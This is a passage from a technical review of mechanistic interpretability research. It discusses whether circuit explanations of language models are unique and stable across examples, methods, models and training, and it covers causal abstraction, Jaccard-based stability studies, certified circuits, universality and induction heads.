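One pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique. It is good if it lets people predict and control the model, so two explanations that do this equally well are both acceptable. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and draw a comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute in which critics showed that an intervention could work by activating a dormant pathway, and so misrepresent the model's mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still supported prediction and control.

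The reply may satisfy someone who only wants to steer one model, but it works less well for claims about stability. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree on every prediction, two circuits that agree on a set of IOI sentences may disagree on other text or after another month of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position but warns that rival explanations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. Someone who wants to recover the network's true algorithm needs uniqueness even more, because the evidence has to rule out every other algorithm.

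Another option is to choose between rival explanations by general scientific criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose preferring explanations that are simple, that hold up on data nobody had when they were written, and that are "hard to vary", meaning that small changes would worsen their balance of accuracy and complexity. These are sensible tie-breakers, and the test on new data is a strong one, but simplicity is less decisive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure it, which may rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation even in their toy networks, and they doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different account because it uses one more node.

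### Stricter standards and causal abstraction

Researchers could also use stricter tests. Part of the variety that Chen and colleagues found seems to come from a loose target. When they used a different search method and required circuits only to get IOI right, the least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34. The stricter target removed much of the variety, but the result is still far from a single circuit.

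Méloux and colleagues suggest going beyond IIA to the full theory of causal abstraction, from which IIA comes. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the two have matching effects. IIA checks this only for the variables a researcher has chosen. The full theory also requires that the algorithm account for all the network's states, and that there be a causal reason for leaving any component out. These requirements would probably exclude many of the 85 XOR circuits, which only had to work after the researchers had deleted the rest of the network.

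How strict the theory is in practice depends on which maps it allows. The simplest assigns each variable its own neurons. Most recent work allows linear maps, which can also find a variable stored along a direction that cuts across many neurons. The definition itself doesn't require linearity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

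- There are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, if not always strictly true. Roughly, the theorem holds because the hidden states contain all the information in the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself and then produce a hidden state that gives the right output. They call this a form of extreme overfitting.

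Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used IOI, Pythia (a family of open language models in many sizes) and a simple algorithm that picks the answer by checking the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in models with random, untrained weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map improved along with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

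These results are a serious problem for unrestricted maps, but two findings limit the problem. First, a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low IIA when they tested it on another. A map that had found something real in the model should have worked on new names, so such tests can expose maps that only fit their training examples. Second, linear maps did not reach high IIA on the untrained models. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

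Restricting the map to linear ones is at least defensible for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, though researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Even a linear map doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high IIA for another.

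### Different circuits for the same computation

Some rival circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism, as with the relabelled gates in the XOR network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

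Bayat Makou and colleagues tested every circuit on every band and concluded that the search had been sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had edges that the others lacked, which made the circuits look specialised, but the edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from one band also worked when swapped into runs on another. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished them.

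This is good evidence that different diagrams can describe one computation, though only at the level of whole components and for simple tasks. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they had almost no shared core. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but equally defensible analyses and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Two circuits with few edges in common may therefore describe the same mechanism or different ones, and researchers can find out only by testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

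## How much a circuit changes with the examples and the method

If a circuit is a property of a model, two researchers who study the same task in the same model should find roughly the same circuit, even if they use different example sentences or slightly different search settings. A researcher can test this on a single model by repeating the search with different examples and settings. The overlap between these repeated searches is also the baseline for any comparison between models or stages of training.

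### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem, much like estimating the average height of a population from a sample. The target is each edge's average effect over all the inputs that count as examples of the task. If S(e, x, x′) is the patching effect of edge e on one pair of clean and corrupted inputs, the target is

μₑ = average of S(e, x, x′) over all pairs (x, x′)

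Researchers can't run every possible IOI sentence, so they estimate μₑ from a finite dataset. They then apply a selection rule, such as a cutoff, to the estimates to get a circuit.

Every step can add variation. An edge's estimated average effect depends on which sentences are in the dataset, and gradient methods such as EAP-IG add approximation errors. The selection rule then either keeps or drops each edge, so a small difference in an estimate can change the circuit. For example, if a researcher keeps every edge with an estimated effect above 0.30, and two edges have true average effects of 0.31 and 0.29, a slightly different set of sentences could easily raise the second edge's estimate above 0.30 and wrongly include it in the circuit.

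Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary between inputs by computing exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI and on the greater-than task (the one about the years of a war). The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. An edge with an average effect of 1 might have an effect of 0.5 on one sentence and 1.5 on another. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the simplest gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

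Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 examples has a standard error of about 5% of the mean, and if the standard deviation equals the mean, about 10%. That is precise enough for the strongest edges, but not for those near the cutoff. Because of the variation between examples, a circuit averaged over a whole dataset may also describe any single sentence badly.

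### Changing the examples

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one experiment they used bootstrap resampling, building 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561. The mean was 0.790 when the researchers generated fresh datasets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89%.

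The averages hide large differences between models. On IOI, the mean Jaccard indices were:

| Model | Resampled examples | Fresh dataset | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are significantly harder to find in more capable models. The resampling results support this, but the base Llama model nearly matches GPT-2 small in the other two columns. The models also come from different families, so size may not explain the gap.

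The order of the columns is also odd, because a fresh dataset of the same size should add roughly as much sampling noise as a resampled one, and so should not give much more stable circuits. In the resampling runs, the base Llama model's IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, compared with about 15% in the other runs. The runs therefore probably differed in more than how the researchers varied the examples, perhaps in the size or make-up of the datasets. The figure of 0.561 is good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but it may not be typical.

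Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task they list, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, and there every resample gave exactly the same circuit.

### Changing the settings

Even with fixed examples, a researcher has to choose how to approximate the effects, how to combine them across examples and what to substitute for the activations outside the circuit. Few papers give strong reasons for their choices. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues searched for the greater-than circuit with two versions of EAP-IG. One summed the scores across examples and replaced activations with their averages, while the other took the median score and used activations from corrupted inputs. The first circuit had 28 edges and the second had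 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared three edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so neither could be preferred for its faithfulness.

They found a similarly low overlap on IOI, 0.071, but this is weaker evidence. The two circuits had only nine and six edges, with one in common. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of examples, and circuits that inaccurate can easily differ from each other.

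A wider search in GPT-2 small gave more encouraging results. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Together, the circuits used only 464 edges, or 1.4% of the model's total. Most of these edges appeared in fewer than 30% of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. The settings therefore had little effect on the pool of candidate edges, but a large effect on which of them a given circuit included.

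The circuit also depends on how the input is corrupted. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the circuit changed with the amount of noise. Some change is expected, since the edges that matter when a name is slightly altered may differ from those that matter when it is removed. But a circuit diagram is incomplete without a description of the corruption used to find it.

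### Components that recur and neurons that don't

The circuits described so far consist of edges between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single MLP neurons, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. Each task's circuit contained the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

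With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in each example's own circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the median was 3.9%. By this measure, component circuits are very stable across examples, but the task has hardly any stable neuron circuit.

The result for components is less encouraging than it looks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 24 components, and on addition these were almost every MLP block in the model and little else. The circuits for the other tasks were not very different. A circuit like that will recur whatever the example, but we learn little about addition from it.

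Ablation confirmed that the component circuits were not specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with a second task, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

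Li and Subramani repeated the IOI search in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features as the units. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. One would expect this if each name has its own features. The model could follow the same procedure every time and still use different features for "Mary" and "Frodo", so a low overlap in features or neurons may be a property of the model rather than a fault in the search.

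The choice of method also strongly affected the results. Li and Subramani repeated every search with relevance patching (RelP), which, like EAP-IG, multiplies activation differences by gradients but uses different rules to compute the gradients. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Knowing the method would therefore help more than knowing the task in predicting which components a circuit contains. Neurons showed the opposite pattern, with an overlap of 0.16 between methods and close to zero between most pairs of tasks.

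Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining. The share of each example's circuit that recurred across examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This could mean the model learned to treat different examples differently. But its accuracy was around chance for most of training, so for much of that time there may have been no working mechanism to find.

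### When different circuits do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 75 Pythia circuits for copying a token and found that different edges can perform the same function. They ran three searches for each frequency band, using different tokens each time.

These repeats show how much of the variation is noise. Circuits from repeated searches had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less, at 0.763 and 0.366. A researcher who ran each search once would have seen only the 0.366 and might well have concluded that the largest model handles rare and common words through different circuits.

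The repeated searches also gave circuits that worked equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the examples from another run in the same band, its accuracy was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on its own examples. The copying mechanism also stayed in place. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core common to every band. The changes came mostly from edges that the search found in only one band, and just 1–2% of those edges appeared in all three runs.

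The search algorithm helps explain this. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated method that tests each edge and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. If two edges carry the same information, the algorithm can remove either of them but not both, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it removes.

How similarly two circuits seem to perform also depends on how strictly researchers test them. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that contributes an edge to the circuit, even those the search did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the common core this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges. Under the lenient test, two quite different circuits could both look nearly perfect because most of the model was still running.

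Even so, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of examples with common words right, but circuits for common words got only 71.7% of examples with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the circuits for rarer words, which contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. By contrast, in their small transformers trained on two rules, circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

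The contrast matters for the instability estimates above, most of which rely on overlap alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index gives every edge equal weight, so variable edges could hide a stable core. Some of the instability in studies that use EAP-IG could also come from weak circuits. On the copying task, in models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered no more than about 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered at least 79%.

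### Guarantees of stability

A simple way to reduce the noise is to repeat the search and keep only the edges found in most runs. In the Pythia study, this raised the circuits' accuracy by about five percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to provide a mathematical guarantee. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs any existing search method on the rest, and does this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component is also left out.

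The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions would be the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image models, Anani and colleagues mostly set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives r = 1. Each example is missing from about 60% of the runs, so replacing it can affect at most 40% of them. A component included in more than 95% of the runs would therefore still be in more than 55%, a majority. Replacing two examples could affect up to 64% of the runs, so a majority would no longer be guaranteed.

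A stronger guarantee requires deleting more data. The largest r that Anani and colleagues report is 59. By the formula, this requires a p of nearly 0.99, so each search uses only about 1% of the examples, which is feasible only with a large dataset.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, they matched the 100% accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than, although the researchers tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best setting. In image classifiers, the procedure tended to drop neurons responding to things that merely appear alongside the target. For example, the certified circuit for digital watches kept neurons for watch faces and dropped some that respond to wrists and hands. The certified circuits also generally changed less than ordinary ones when the researchers repeated the search on images from other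 datasets.

On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right 7% of the time. This gap can't be a sign of faithfulness, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on the crocodile images.

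The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not changes to the search method, the kind of corruption or the model. If EAP-IG consistently picks an edge that the model doesn't use, the procedure will certify that edge.

### Using circuit consistency to predict behaviour

Not all variation between circuits is noise. If a model solves two versions of a problem by different means, its circuits for them ought to differ, and it may do well on one version and badly on the other. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested whether circuits can reveal this. Sun avoids the selection step by giving every edge a score, the average change in performance when a researcher ablates it, and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if they rank the edges in the same order and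 around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The stability of a model's circuit on a task is then

stability = lowest value, over the chosen ways of dividing the task, of the average ρ between its subtasks

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B added pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each, which made 64 subtasks, one for each ordered pair of lengths. When Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. This separation would not be expected if the model had learned that order doesn't matter in addition, and Gemma's accuracy did depend on the order. It got 63% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a three-digit one, but 41% when the three-digit number came first. The number of groups depends on the cutoff, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks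 fall into one group. However, a map of the circuits that used no cutoff showed similar clusters.

Another experiment shows that more stability is not always better. Parentheses make no difference to a logical expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False", yet the small model phi-1.5 had different soft circuits for such expressions with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but Sun counts this in the model's favour, and its accuracy held up much better. Different circuits are therefore a warning sign only if someone knows which inputs the model should treat alike. That is easy to know in arithmetic and logic, but much harder for most of what people ask language models to do.

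Sun's evidence covers a few tasks and models. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

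For each format, de Varda and colleagues found the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. They based the scores on the model's own answers, because the neurons behind the correct answer would be of little interest in a format where the model is nearly always wrong. The circuit for digits had an average Jaccard index of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish one and 0.069 with the Italian one. These values are low, but two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.005. Accuracy in the three languages followed the same order. Across the 13 models, overlap correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish, while the correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant.

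The pattern also held for individual problems. Answers in words were almost always wrong when the neurons from the digit circuit contributed little to them. They were right more often when those neurons contributed a lot, but far from always.

Measuring how uncertain the model is about its next token can make much the same prediction with less computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, about the same as the circuit's 11.0%. It accounted for much more than the circuit did in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit still added some information in all three languages, and it predicted correctness at least as well as two classifiers the researchers had trained on the model's activations.

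Overlaps of 0.145 and 0.069 would both fail the 0.8 standard that Méloux and colleagues propose, but the difference between them accompanies a large difference in accuracy. A low overlap can therefore still be informative when compared with another measured the same way. De Varda and colleagues have no theory of why overlap and accuracy are related, because they know which neurons the formats share but not what those neurons compute.

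## When two models count as having the same circuit

The Jaccard index measures how many parts two circuits share. This works within a single model, where head 3 in layer 4 is the same head in every search. Two separately trained models may number their parts the same way, but they have no parts in common, so head 3 in layer 4 of one model has no built-in counterpart in the other. Anyone who says that both models have "the same circuit" therefore has to explain what "the same" means.

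### Why a head's number means nothing

Suppose a layer has N neurons. Neuron j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a non-linear function σ and passes on the result through its outgoing weights aⱼ. The layer's output is

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the terms that the next layer adds up, so the output stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this permutation symmetry. Attention heads have the same symmetry because a layer adds their outputs together. The 14-million-parameter Pythia model has six layers of four heads. Each layer's heads can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are 24⁶, or about 191 million, ways to renumber the model's heads without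 changing its output.

Training doesn't favour one numbering of a layer's attention heads over another. The starting weights are random, and a start with heads 1 and 3 swapped is as likely as the original. Training on the same data from the swapped start would give the same final network, but with heads 1 and 3 swapped. So if one of the four heads in a layer comes to track the previous token, it is equally likely to be any of the four.

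In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in this Pythia model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is essentially no reason to expect the same head numbers in a retrained copy. There is more reason to expect the same layer, because layers run in a fixed order and layer 4 can use layer 3's output.

Even the number of heads can be arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that two heads with the same attention pattern can replace one without changing the layer's output, if the first writes, say, 30% of the original head's output and the second writes 70%. One model might therefore use two heads where another uses one, and pairing their heads one to one would leave a head unmatched.

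### Trott's five axes

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes his approach from neuroscience. No two brains are identical, so neuroscientists compare cells by properties such as gene expression, connections and apparent function. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for circuits:

- **Function:** the components do the same job. For example, ablating the noun phrase heads causes similar errors in both models.
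- **Position:** the components are in similar places. This can mean the same absolute position, such as layer 3, or the same relative one, such as halfway up the stack.
- **Development:** the components form at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- **Relations:** the components interact with other parts in the same way. An induction head, for example, uses what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer.
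- **Configuration:** the components have similar geometry, such as weights in the same region of weight space.

Trott treats function as the minimum standard and probably the only necessary axis. The other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, or show how circuits with the same function differ. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, and Trott knows of no research that has tested them on the fifth.

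Configuration is hard to compare because different weights can produce the same head. A head computes where to attend by combining two matrices, called the query and key matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that a matching change to the key matrix can cancel a change to the query matrix, though some ways of encoding position limit which changes work. A fair comparison would therefore use the product of the two matrices, which these changes do not affect.

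Whether two models count as having the same circuit can depend heavily on the choice of axis, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two models each read A B C A B and predict C. Model 1 uses the textbook induction circuit, in which the first head marks C as coming after B and the second uses that mark to find C. In Model 2, one head at the final B finds the earlier B and passes on its position, and a second head copies the token one place later.

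| Axis | Model 1 (6 layers) | Model 2 (12 layers) | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Ablation cuts accuracy on repeated sequences from 95% to 5% | Ablation cuts accuracy on repeated sequences from 95% to 5% | Yes |
| Absolute position | Layers 2 and 3 | Layers 4 and 6 | No |
| Relative position | One-third and halfway up | One-third and halfway up | Yes |
| Development | Forms after 2 billion tokens | Forms after 2 billion tokens | Yes |
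| Relations | The second head searches for a mark left by the first | The second head uses a position found by the first | No |
| Configuration | The second head's weights match tokens to marks | The second head's weights match positions | No |

Someone who looked only at function, relative position and development would say the two models have the same circuit. But if a researcher shifted the position that the first head in Model 2 passes on, the model would copy the wrong token. The researcher couldn't do this in Model 1, because its second head never receives that position. So an intervention may not work the same way in two models even if they agree on most of the axes.

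### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested development and position on a very simple component, a head that attends to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each size. For a sentence of n tokens, head h gets the score

Rₕ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ Aₕ(i, i − 1), for i = 2, …, n

where Aₕ(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when processing token i. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. One that spread its attention evenly over the current token and everything before it would score about 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens. Trott computed the scores on sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in training, and followed the highest score of any head in each model.

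This score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. Its curves correlated on average at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher.

The correlations are less impressive than they look because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated. Larger models may also have higher peaks partly because they have more heads, and the best of many heads tends to score higher than the best of a few. Still, such similar timing across 36 runs is good evidence that the timing is not an accident of one seed. All the models learned from the same data, so these runs don't test whether the timing would stay the same with different data.

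Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The findings on position also did not hold when he measured attention differently, dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, although the findings on timing did.

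None of this shows what the heads do. Trott calls his measure "purely behavioral" and treats high-scoring heads as candidates. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but a separate computation determines what the head copies. Two heads could both attend to the previous token while one copies the token's identity and the other copies only whether it was a noun. A head could also give 90% of its attention to the previous token and write almost nothing to the residual stream, or write something that no later component uses. To establish that the heads do the same thing, a researcher would have to intervene on them in each model and compare the effects.

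### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous circuits form across models, but did not specify how close the analogy has to be. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. In small networks trained on algebra, they found a single algorithm throughout, but networks trained from different seeds used different versions of it from a fixed family.

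The difference greatly affects how much work each new model requires. If strong universality holds, a researcher can study one model carefully and expect to find the same circuit in the next. If only weak universality holds, researchers need to study many models to learn which circuits the family contains, then check which of them each new model uses. That is still much easier than starting from scratch. Chughtai and colleagues think the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined may exist even if the strong form is false. It would list the possible features, but not which of them a particular model has.

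Trott argues that even if automated tools could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers would then have a vast number of circuits and would still need a vocabulary for describing their similarities and differences.

### The same algorithm in different parts

Strong universality requires models to have the same parts (features and connections), while weak universality requires only that they share an algorithm. Splitting one head into two changes the parts but not the algorithm. Similar parts can also serve different algorithms, as induction heads do when they point to an earlier name in the IOI circuit.

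Whether two algorithms are the same depends on the level of detail in their descriptions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count. Described in detail, all six are different, but at a coarser level there are only two, sorting and counting. At the coarsest level, "take the list and give the right answer", there is only one, and every model that can do the task implements it.

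Sun and Toneva also propose a test of whether two models share an algorithm that doesn't require working out what the algorithm is. They make altered versions of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a version of one model is more similar to another version of that model than to a version of the other model, and they do this for both models. Two versions count as similar if a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if versions of the same model are always more similar to each other than to versions of the other model, and 1 if the two models can't be told apart by similarity.

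To test the congruity score, Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to run the six algorithms and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a match.

They then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.92 among the GPT-2 models and 0.73 among the Pythia models, but 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier circuit studies, which had found one IOI circuit across Pythia sizes and a different one in GPT-2. The result is weaker evidence than the hand-built test, though, because nobody wrote these models' algorithms. Models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar even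 if they perform IOI differently. The method also requires an already identified circuit, so any mistakes about which components are outside that circuit carry over into the results.

### When sameness is too easy to find

If the standard for sameness is loose enough, universality is trivially true. Any two models that can do IOI have some components whose removal stops them from doing it. If having such components is enough to count as having the same circuit, then every model that can do IOI has the same IOI circuit, and the claim adds nothing to the fact that they can all do the task.

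Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, on a naive account of what it takes to run a program, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats this theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind. With unrestricted maps, any two networks that solve a task share every algorithm for it, so saying that they share one is uninformative.

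Allowing only linear maps helps, but a test can still find a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary English language model with one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose a researcher picks a new direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction, and swaps the activations along it between a sentence about a man and one about a woman. The difference in gender then shifts the activations along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". A researcher using the usual test would wrongly conclude that the model chooses its verbs by the gender of the subject. The paper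 also reports such spurious features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Two models could therefore pass the same test for a circuit that neither of them uses.

A better answer is to require predictions that could fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that almost any mapping may count as an implementation, but denies that all such mappings explain much. It argues that people rarely want to understand one exact set of inputs and outputs at one moment, and that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. Its example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A child who has learned a general rule for comparing relations should also be able to do this with arrows, provided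 they can tell up from down.

Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to predict that repeating the other name would cause errors, and it did. Someone who claims that a second model has the same circuit should expect similar errors there, and should be able to predict which heads, if ablated, would prevent the model from detecting the repeated name. If those predictions fail, the two circuits are at most loosely similar in function. Any test for a shared circuit must also be one that some pairs of models fail, so Sun and Toneva's test on algorithms known to be different is especially useful. An untrained network is another good control, because a method that finds the circuit there too has not shown that two trained models share anything they learned.

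## Circuits during training and after fine-tuning

Two checkpoints of one training run have the same heads, unlike two separately trained models. Researchers can therefore check separately whether the same heads still do a task and whether the model still uses the same algorithm for it. The heads doing the task can change while the algorithm stays the same, or the reverse.

### The abrupt formation of induction heads

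Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token) between the 50th and 500th tokens.

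In models with at least two layers, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

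Individual predictions changed as expected from induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

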